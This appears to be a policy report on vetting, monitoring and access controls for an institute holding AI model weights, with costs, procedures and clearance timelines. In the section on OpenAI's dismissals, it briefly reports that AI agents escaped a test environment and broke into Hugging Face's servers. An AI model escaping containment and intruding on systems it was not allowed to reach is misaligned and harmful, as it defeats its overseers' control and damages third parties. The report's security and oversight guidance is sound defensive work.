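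An affiliation is also not evidence of wrongdoing. Han could find these ties because researchers had listed them on their papers. Even a job at a Chinese military institution proved to be weak evidence against the five visiting scientists whose charges prosecutors dropped in 2021. The ties are also uncommon and becoming rarer. Only 2% of researchers had a US and a restricted affiliation in the same year, and the share of federally supported publications with a restricted affiliation fell by 30% between 2018 and 2025.

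Digital Science has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Strengthen research security* advertises a screening product, built on the same database, to funders and research institutions. Han's advice to screen all researchers consistently and keep monitoring them would help sell that product. But a company that wanted only to alarm its customers would be unlikely to stress that the problem is modest and shrinking, and Han also advises institutions to match their checks to the sensitivity of the research.

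### One visit from request to exit

Suppose Jonas Lind, a fictional Swedish postdoc, wants to spend March to August 2027 at the example institute. A university in Stockholm employs him, and he needs to query one unreleased model.

| Stage | What the institute does | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A named employee agrees to host him and states the project, the model and the dates | A guest whose purpose nobody can explain |
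| Review | The security office reads his CV, checks his references and asks about past posts, outside funding and his next job | A form that shows only his current employer |
| Approval | Someone other than the host approves the visit in writing, for this project only | A host who waves through a friend |
| Arrival | He gets his own account, which reaches only that model and limits how many queries he can send, and a laptop from the institute | Borrowed logins and files on private computers |
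| Midpoint | The host confirms that the project is the same; new work needs a new request | Access that grows through small favors |
| Exit | Every account expires on August 31 unless someone approves an extension | A former guest who can still log in from Stockholm |

The host should be an employee who works with the visitor every week. A professor who signs for ten guests and then goes on sabbatical cannot notice much. Someone visiting just to give a talk needs only a host, a badge that expires that evening and an escort past any locked door.

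Hosts also have to start early. Since September 1, 2026, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, one of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories, has put foreign visitors from every country through the department's access program. Before then, only visitors from countries on the department's sensitive list went through it. The host submits a request, and the visitor supplies a CV, a visa and other information. Berkeley Lab tells hosts that its staff typically need 21 days after they have everything. For nationals of sensitive countries, the department must also approve the visit, and the process takes 60 days.

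For a visit starting on March 1, the file would have to be complete by February 8 in the first case and by December 31 in the second. Because the file includes the visa, the waiting period probably cannot begin until the visa is issued. An institute outside the Energy Department can set shorter periods, but it should publish them so that hosts don't promise start dates the security office cannot meet.

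The exit stage is the easiest to get wrong, because a visitor's access is rarely in one place. Lind may have logins for the institute's network and the developer's platform, a key that lets his software query the model, and access to shared folders and chat channels. Taking back his badge removes none of these. The institute should list each kind of access when it grants it and work through the same list when the visit ends. An automatic end date also helps, because a busy host may forget to close an account. If Lind needs three more months, the host can ask for them and explain why.

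### What to watch

People's circumstances change between formal checks, whether the institute rescreens them every six months or every ten years. Monitoring can detect some of these changes before the next check.

Bulk copying is the easiest to measure, but an alarm based only on daily totals will miss someone who copies slowly. Linwei Ding uploaded more than 500 Google files over about a year, or roughly ten a week. The system should add up each person's copying over months as well as days. For the 60 people who can only query models, it should count the answers they collect, because someone could train a rival model on those answers. For the 12 who can copy weights, any transfer out of the protected network should raise an alarm, whatever its size, because a thief can split a large file into small pieces.

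Access to files outside a person's project is another useful warning sign. A researcher who tests a model's chemistry knowledge has little reason to open the developer's notes on how the model was trained. To notice this, the institute needs an up-to-date record of who works on what. Even then, the institute would not catch someone like the researchers convicted in Japan and South Korea, who passed on work from their own laboratories.

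Changes of role cause trouble because people tend to keep old permissions when they receive new ones. If a custodian moves to a job that requires only querying models, the institute should remove the permission to copy weights that day. Otherwise the number of people who can copy weights can grow from 12 to 15 without anyone deciding that the institute needs more. Someone who becomes a custodian should get permission to copy weights only after the deeper check.

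New outside ties rarely appear in logs, so the institute has to ask about them every year and require people to report important changes in between. Technical records may still help in a few cases. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China, and comparing door records with login locations might have revealed this.

Most of these alarms will have innocent causes. If each of the 72 people who work with unreleased models sets one off by mistake on 1% of working days, the institute will get about 180 false alarms in a year of 250 working days. The institute can manage that many if an engineer can settle most of them in ten minutes by asking which file the person copied and why, but not if every alarm leads to a formal interview.

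The institute also has to watch the people who run the monitoring. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes what the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, changed after its contractor Edward Snowden leaked classified files in 2013. The agency monitored staff for abnormal behavior, commissioned independent audits and required two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks. The article gives no figures on how well this worked. Independent audits are still worth adopting, because an administrator who can edit the logs can delete the record of their own actions. The institute can send a second copy of the logs to a server that none of the 12 custodians controls.

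### Two people to move a file

Suppose that an engineer at the example institute needs to move the weights to a new server. A two-person procedure could work like this:

1. The engineer files a request that names the file, the destination, the reason and the date for deleting any extra copy.
2. A second custodian checks the request against an approved project and signs it from their own account and device.
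3. The storage system releases the decryption key only after it receives both approvals.
4. The system records a digital fingerprint of the file before and after the move, which shows whether anyone altered it on the way.
5. The second custodian confirms that the old copy is gone, including from backups.

A dishonest custodian who could choose among eleven colleagues would pick the one least likely to read the request. The system should therefore choose the second person from whoever is on duty. It should exclude anyone whose career depends on the first person, such as a doctoral student they supervise or a visitor who needs a reference from them, because that person could hardly refuse.

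Two approvals add little if one administrator can switch the system off, so changing permissions or disabling the logs should also require a second person. But if an institute demands two signatures for every experiment, custodians will soon sign without looking. Researchers can instead run ordinary experiments through the restricted interface under a standing approval, reserving the two-person rule for rare and dangerous operations.

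The institute also needs a plan for emergencies. If a server fails at night while the second custodian is asleep, someone will want to bypass the rule. Keeping two custodians on call is inconvenient with a staff of 12, but it is better than an emergency password that one person can use alone.

### Leaving

An institute should look most closely at copying in the weeks around a resignation. Anthony Levandowski, Chenguang Gong and Peter Kisang Kim all took files shortly before changing jobs. Kim copied his before he resigned, so a review covering only activity after someone gives notice would miss copying like his. A review going back 90 days would cover a case like Kim's, but not Ding's first uploads, which were much older.

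The review should be routine for everyone who leaves one of the 72 posts, including people who retire or leave on good terms, so that nobody has to explain why the institute checked one colleague and not another. Most departing researchers will have copied something, such as their own papers or teaching slides, so a written list of what they may keep would prevent many arguments.

When a custodian gives notice, the institute should remove their permission to copy weights the same day and assign any remaining transfers to someone else. The custodian can usually keep their email and ordinary work until they leave. On the last day, staff should close every account on the list, collect devices and change any password or key the custodian shared with others. They should also tell the model's developer, which may have issued its own logins. A short final conversation can cover what remains confidential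 and what the custodian still has at home. A week later, someone should try the old accounts to make sure they no longer work.

Institutes are responsible for removing access that staff no longer need, even when those staff are staying. Jasmine Wang, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired around the start of October 2026, had permission to use an executive's mailbox for recruiting. By her account, she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and it did not. She says the executive's messages kept arriving in her inbox, and that she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again. Wang wrote that OpenAI later cited her access to an executive's email as the reason for firing her. If her account is accurate, OpenAI would not have had that reason if IT had removed the access when she first asked.

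### What monitoring does to trust

Colleagues often notice behaviour that logs don't record, but they report it only if they trust whoever receives the report. An institute should give staff a named contact for concerns about a colleague, who is not that colleague's manager, and ask staff to describe what the person did. The contact can then check the report against the institute's records before telling anyone else.

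An institute can use the same logs that help it catch a thief to find out who spoke to an auditor, a journalist or a member of parliament. People who know this may stop putting concerns in writing or move their conversations to private phones. The institute then loses warnings about its own mistakes and sees less of what it wanted to monitor. People may also grow resentful, which the "critical path" account of insider harm treats as a danger in itself. Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026) covers a report that found academics critical of heightened security measures, though criticism alone doesn't show how much work the measures prevented.

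Clear limits on monitoring reduce the damage it does. The institute should monitor its own systems and devices, tell staff what it records and for how long, and rely mostly on automatic alarms rather than on people reading the records. The two-person rule should also apply to investigators, so someone outside the security office should approve the reason before an investigator opens a named person's records.

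### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni shows how badly a dispute over handling rules can go. In July 2026, a group of the company's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

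OpenAI said an internal inquiry had confirmed that the three researchers broke its policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It later said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives the fullest version of OpenAI's case, which is that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo said the company did not fire people for raising concerns. But OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

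The researchers give a very different account. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the working norms of the time. They deny leaking information to the press about a kind of model that is harder to monitor. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. A guard then took his badge and walked him out. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property.

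It was reported later in the month that OpenAI had checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Greenblatt then worked at Redwood Research, which investigated the incident at Hugging Face together with METR. On October 29, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain, by November 13, what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them.

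The public evidence does not settle who is right. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, and they also destroy a record that might have cleared the sender. The most useful disagreement is about the rules, which OpenAI calls clear and the researchers say the company was still developing for an unprecedented investigation. Before an outside evaluation starts, an institute should write down what the evaluators may see, who may send it and which channel keeps a record. Staff then know the limits, and an investigator can show whether someone crossed them.

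The researchers also say that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible. If an employer gives no specific reason for a dismissal, the remaining staff cannot tell which conduct to avoid, so their safest choice is to stop talking to outsiders. OpenAI could have cut the three researchers' access immediately, as a cautious employer might, and still given them written reasons and a chance to reply.

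### A protected route for concerns

A hotline does not solve this by itself. OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline," according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The company had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner that year, a researcher who says he had written a memo warning of weak security. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarizes his account and cautions that it is only one side. A security office should want such memos because they describe the weaknesses a thief would use.

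Concerns also have to reach someone who can act on them. The House letter says that months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to be done quickly so the models could ship on time. A public institute can face similar pressure when a developer gives it two weeks to test a model before launch.

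The example institute should therefore name at least two people to whom anyone, including a visitor, can take a safety concern without asking a manager first. One could be a governing board member and another an official at the public body that funds the institute. These contacts need permission to see confidential material, or staff will have to either describe the problem vaguely or break the rules. The written policy should say that staff may show the contacts test results and internal messages but may not send them weights or working attack code. A reviewer can inspect those on the institute's own machines.

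The institute also has to agree this route with any company whose model it holds, because a tester who reports a dangerous ability to the funder could otherwise breach the company's confidentiality terms. Messages to the two contacts should stay outside routine monitoring, and the security office should not search logs to find out who sent them.

Reporting a concern cannot make someone immune from investigation, since a thief could file a complaint as cover. If one of the 12 custodians complains on Monday and copies weights without approval on Tuesday, the institute has to suspend that custodian's access to the weights at once. But when it suspends or dismisses anyone who has recently raised a concern, a person outside the management line and the security office should examine the evidence within a few days. The reviewer should ask whether the institute would have done the same to someone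 who had copied the same file and never complained.

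## What an institute can impose alone and what needs the state

Interviews, logs, exit reviews and second approvals take money and staff time. Before an institute agrees to hold a company's weights, it should work out what the scheme would cost and which parts it cannot buy. The figures below assume that the example institute is an American nonprofit that receives federal grants but is not part of any government department.

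### The first-year bill

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most US background investigations and sells them to other federal bodies, whole or in parts. For the year starting October 2026, it charges $1,139 for a detailed interview with the person under review, $424 for an interview with someone who knows them and $12 for a credit check (DCSA, 2025). A nonprofit cannot buy these services from DCSA, but the prices are a fair guide to what an outside investigator might charge.

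| Group | Added checks | Who does them | Wait before access | Cost per person | Yearly repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Identity, right to work, job history, convictions | Personnel office and a commercial screening firm | 2 weeks (est.) | $100 (est.) | None, unless the person changes posts |
| The 72 who work with unreleased models | References, outside ties, publications | Vetting officer | 3 weeks (est.) | 6 hours of staff time (est.) | New declaration, 2 hours (est.) |
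| The 12 who can copy weights | Interviews with the person and three referees, finances | Outside investigator and vetting officer | 6 weeks (est.) | $2,423 | New interview and credit check, $1,151 |

One vetting officer could manage this. If each basic check takes an hour and each custodian's file takes 15 hours on top of the other checks, the first round needs 912 hours, a little over half a working year. The officer would spend the rest of the year on visitors, departures and inquiries.

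Criminal records seldom hold up a basic check. In England and Wales, DBS's *Police Performance Information* (2026) gives an average of 0.7 days for a basic criminal-record check in July, and since October DBS has charged £20 for one. Former employers who don't answer emails cause longer delays, as do police forces abroad.

| Item | First year |
|---|---|
| Basic checks on 300 people | $30,000 (est.) |
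| Interviews and credit checks for 12 custodians | $29,076 |
| One vetting officer | $150,000 (est.) |
| One and a half security engineers, for access controls and logs | $300,000 (est.) |
| Legal advice, appeals and an outside audit of the logs | $60,000 (est.) |
| Log storage, loan laptops and locks | $120,000 (est.) |
| Total | About $689,000 |

The total is about $2,300 per person at the institute. It leaves out the researchers' own time, perhaps 240 hours for forms and interviews. If a quarter of the staff and visitors change each year, later years would cost about $565,000.

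The checks account for less than a tenth of the first-year total. Even if salaries and equipment cost half as much as assumed, their share would be 16%. An institute that skips the custodians' interviews therefore saves little. The largest item, about 44% of the total, pays for the engineers who run the access limits and logs. Those controls would also have done more than interviews to stop the known thieves.

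The institute could put the scheme in place in about six months:

1. In the first month, engineers list who can reach what and remove every permission that nobody needs. This costs almost nothing and helps immediately.
2. In the second and third months, the vetting officer checks the 12 custodians, while engineers set up the logs and two-person approvals.
3. From the fourth month to the sixth, the officer checks the other 60 people who work with unreleased models, then everyone else.

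No weights should arrive until an engineer has tried to copy a dummy file alone and failed.

### Clearances are cheap but slow

If a federal agency sponsored the 12 custodians for Top Secret clearances, the investigations would cost $5,890 each, or $70,680 in all, plus $990 for each person who needed inquiries abroad. DCSA also offers continuous vetting, which automatically checks an enrolled person's records, for $83.40 a year. Replacing the private interviews with the clearance investigations would add about 6% to the first-year bill.

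The lower levels of British clearance cost even less. The Civil Aviation Authority charges £115 for a Counter Terrorist Check and £150 for a Security Check for airport and airline workers (CAA, 2026). Security Cleared Jobs' *How much does security clearance cost in the UK?* puts a first Developed Vetting application at £2,850.

Fees like these do not always cover the intelligence work. Australia's vetting agency, AGSVA, says its fees exclude the cost of assessments by the domestic intelligence service. A British defence minister said much the same about his department's figures (Hansard, 2003).

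| Clearance | Published time |
|---|---|
| US Secret | 156 days, for the fastest 90% of cases |
| US Top Secret | 227 days, for the fastest 90% of cases |
| UK Counter Terrorist Check and Security Check | Target of 25 days for 85% of cases |
| UK Developed Vetting | Target of 95 days for 85% of cases |
| Australia, lowest level (Baseline) | Median of 21 working days |
| Australia, highest level (Positive Vetting) | Median of 184 working days |

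The American figures come from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) and cover contractors' staff in the last quarter of 2025. Investigations have since become faster. Jones's *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs* reports that Top Secret investigations averaged 57 days in the following quarter, down from 163 days three quarters earlier. But officials still have to make a decision after the investigation. The Australian medians, which AGSVA (2026) updated in late November, have risen at every level since the last financial year.

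Waits for British security vetting can grow quickly. The NAO, Britain's public spending auditor, found that officials completed only 7% of Developed Vetting cases within the target time in April 2022, and that renewals were taking 255 days on average that November (*Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*, 2023). In November 2025, a minister said the service was now consistently meeting its targets (Parallel Parliament, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, 2025). Five months later, the same minister declined to tell a member of Parliament the longest recent wait (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026), so an institute can plan around the target but has no way to estimate the worst case.

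Suppose the example institute hires an engineer as a custodian for $200,000 a year, including overheads. If the engineer had nothing to do during the 227-day wait, the delay would cost about $124,000, or 21 times the price of the investigation. The institute can avoid most of this loss by having the engineer query models in the meantime. A visitor who needs the weights themselves would spend almost a third of a two-year fellowship waiting.

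### What only a government can do

| Question | What the institute can do alone | What needs a government |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person's history true? | Check documents, degrees and past jobs | Make official inquiries abroad |
| Does the person have hidden ties? | Ask for declarations, read contracts and publications | Search intelligence records |
| May the person have access? | Grant or refuse access to its own systems | Grant a security clearance |
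| Is the person taking files? | Limit access, keep logs, require a second approval | Search homes and private devices, prosecute |

The most serious gap in an institute's own vetting is its lack of access to intelligence records. If a foreign intelligence officer poses as a university administrator and acts as a candidate's referee, the institute will probably receive a convincing reference. A security service might recognize the referee's name, but only if the government already has a record of it.

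An institute cannot get government clearances for its staff just by paying more. According to RAND, an American clearance requires a federal sponsor and a need for classified information. In Britain, a government notice on Find a Tender names UKSV as the only supplier of national security vetting. The US Department of Energy has its own clearance program, but its *Personnel Security* (2022) limits clearances to people who need access to classified information or certain nuclear material, and a company's model weights are not in either category.

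Some governments check people in sensitive private jobs without giving them a security clearance. AusCheck, an Australian government service, runs background checks for airports, ports and other critical infrastructure. It charges A$136 under its health security scheme, which covers people who handle dangerous biological agents. In the United States, operators of nuclear power plants must send workers' fingerprints to the FBI through the nuclear regulator. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of AI model weight security, cites that regulator as a precedent for AI. Nevo proposed in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that federal agencies design a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access, with changes to employment law if necessary.

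Such a scheme would suit a public institute better than clearances. It could cover foreign staff and visitors, and lawmakers could include a right of appeal.

### The vetting help promised in June 2026

The US government has offered AI companies some help with vetting. In early June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mainly concerns military and intelligence uses of AI. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. That period ended in early October.

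A partnership "may include" help with personnel vetting, warnings about threats, and joint exercises to find weaknesses in models, but no agency has to provide any particular kind of help. The memorandum contains no vetting standard or budget for this work, and it gives companies no right they could enforce in court.

Khawam and Schnabel suggest that agencies could keep sensitive intelligence to themselves and send the employer only a recommendation about a person's access. This could ease the conflict with California's law on outside background reports, which lets candidates ask for a copy. But a researcher who loses access because of an unexplained recommendation cannot correct a mistaken name or an old affiliation. An institute that receives such advice should use it only to decide on access to model weights, and press the agency to let someone independent review the file.

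Public institutes cannot count on this help, because the memorandum offers it only to companies. Federal laboratories need it least, since their parent departments can already order investigations. The example institute would be neither a company nor a federal laboratory, so its best chance is probably through the developer whose weights it holds. If that developer joins a partnership, it could ask the agencies to vet the institute's 12 custodians along with the developer's own staff. The memorandum does not forbid this, but an agency would not have to agree. An institute in another country would have to ask its own government.

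### Why private vetting may not stop a leading state

Thiergart and colleagues designed their SL5 draft to defend against operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. An opponent with those resources could prepare a candidate with a real degree, real publications and sincere referees, or approach an honest custodian years after the interview. The draft's first open question is whether private vetting can ever be adequate against this threat.

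The draft suggests that an organization could get government help by taking on classified contracts, agreeing to exchange information with the government, or seeking a new law. Classified contracts would give an agency a reason to sponsor the custodians, but they would exclude most foreign staff and bring secrecy rules that many universities refuse to accept. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled what screening of non-US citizens would count as equivalent.

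Even good government vetting would not be enough against the most capable states. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against those states, and expected purpose-built data centers to cost tens of billions of dollars. More thorough staff interviews cannot bring a public institute of 300 people up to that standard.

### Three reasons to hold weights

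How much of the scheme an institute needs depends on whose weights it holds and how long they must stay secret.

| | Weights due for publication within months | The institute's own weights, kept private | A company's unreleased frontier weights, held for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Tampering, or theft before safety tests end | Theft or misuse for as long as the file exists | Theft by a foreign state or a rival company |
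| Checks on custodians | Basic checks and references | The full private scheme | The full scheme, with government investigations in place of private interviews |
| Other measures | Few copiers, logs, two approvals, signed files | The same, plus yearly rescreening and a yearly decision on whether to keep the file | The same, plus a separate secure room and a deletion date |
| First-year cost | About $385,000 (est.) | About $689,000 (est.) | About $731,000 (est.), before building work |

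If an institute plans to publish a model within months, few long-term secrets are at stake, so asking the model's custodians about their debts or travel would be hard to justify. A Top Secret clearance might also not come through until after the release. The institute should still limit copying from the start, in case it decides to withhold the model after safety tests.

An institute can end the insider risk to its own private weights by publishing or deleting the file. Each year of secrecy costs roughly $565,000, so the director should have to explain every year why the model is worth that expense. It may not be worth it for a model that predicts the strength of alloys, but it might be for one that could help someone design a pathogen. In that case, the institute should ask its government for help with vetting.

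When an institute holds a company's frontier weights, the company bears much of the loss if someone steals them. The company may also be a target for states that would never have noticed the institute. The two should agree in writing who may have access, how soon the institute must report a suspected theft, and when it will delete every copy.

Often the institute should not accept a copy of the model's weights. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as medium and the risk of accidental exposure as low when outside testers can query a model, and rate both risks as high when testers can read the weights. If queries can answer the research question, the institute gains little by holding the weights.

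It should also decline if any of the following is true:

- A leading state is likely to target the model, and no government will vet the custodians.
- The institute cannot keep two qualified custodians on call.
- It has no reliable record of who can copy files.
- The developer refuses to set a deletion date or demands a nationality rule that would be unlawful.

Some tests need access to the model's weights. Researchers can run those on the developer's premises or send code for the developer to run. The developer then learns what is being tested and could interfere, so researchers should keep some test questions secret until just before the test. This gives up some independence, but it is better than undermining the security of the only well-protected copies by making a poorly protected one.

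### Objections from researchers and their employers

Researchers may fear that a scheme built for 12 people will spread to everyone and limit their academic freedom. The institute can write into its rules that the other 288 need no permission to travel, meet foreign colleagues or choose a research subject. A developer that reviews draft papers for confidential information should have a deadline, such as 30 days.

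The strictest controls are harder to reconcile with research. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding on machines with direct access to the weights and require staff to test and sign every program before running it there. Interpretability researchers often work by trying something, looking at the result and changing the code. They could develop their methods on public models and run only the finished code on the protected one, but they would miss whatever is peculiar to the protected model. If that makes the research pointless, the institute no longer has a good reason to hold the weights.

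Custodians accept more intrusive checks than their colleagues, often for less than a company would pay. Paying each of the 12 custodians an extra $30,000 a year would cost $360,000, more than half the first-year bill. Few public institutes could afford that, and civil service pay scales may forbid it. Institutes can more easily pay people in full during the wait for clearance and leave out checks that the post doesn't need. If they still can't recruit custodians, they should test models without holding them.

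**Small talent pools.** Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many may now be citizens, but a citizens-only rule for custodians would still exclude some of the best candidates. In a small country, the few people who understand the work may also have trained together, so one professor could be a candidate's referee, supervisor and second approver. Such a country could accept clearances from allied governments, borrow an outside reviewer, or send its researchers to test models elsewhere.

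**Staff of partner universities.** The institute and the university that employs a visitor should sign an agreement before the visit, because only the university can discipline the visitor. The university would confirm which checks it has made and promise to report a suspension or departure within a day. The institute would not share interview notes or financial details, which the university does not need.

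A suspension could also prevent a doctoral student from finishing their thesis. The supervisor should therefore plan a version of the project that uses only public models. If the university refuses to sign, its staff can still work at the institute, but without access to unreleased models.

### Early signs of failure

Staff may be finding ways around a scheme that looks complete on paper. The institute can use its existing records to count most of the following each month.

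| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The number of custodians rises from 12 to 15, or temporary exemptions keep getting renewed | Managers find it easier to grant access than to refuse it | Remove one permission for each new one, and let no exemption last more than 30 days |
| One account is active in two places at once | Approval takes so long that colleagues share logins | Close the account, then shorten the wait |
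| A custodian's post stays empty for six months, or candidates withdraw when they hear about the vetting | The checks are too slow or too intrusive for the pay | Drop checks that have never changed a decision, or move work out of the post |
| Second approvals arrive within seconds | Custodians sign without reading | Reduce the number of operations that need two people |
| Nobody declares a new outside post all year | Staff fear the consequences, or nobody reads the forms | Publish anonymous examples of posts the institute has approved |
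| Rescreening is months late | The vetting officer has too much work | Screen fewer people before hiring more officers |

Shared accounts need the fastest response, because they make the logs unreliable as evidence. If two people use one login, the institute cannot tell which of them copied a file, and an innocent colleague may come under suspicion.

Empty custodian posts put the two-person rule at risk. With only three custodians left, each would be on call two nights out of three, and someone would soon propose dropping the rule at night. The institute should decide in advance how many custodians it needs, perhaps six, and agree with the developer to delete the weights if the number falls below that.
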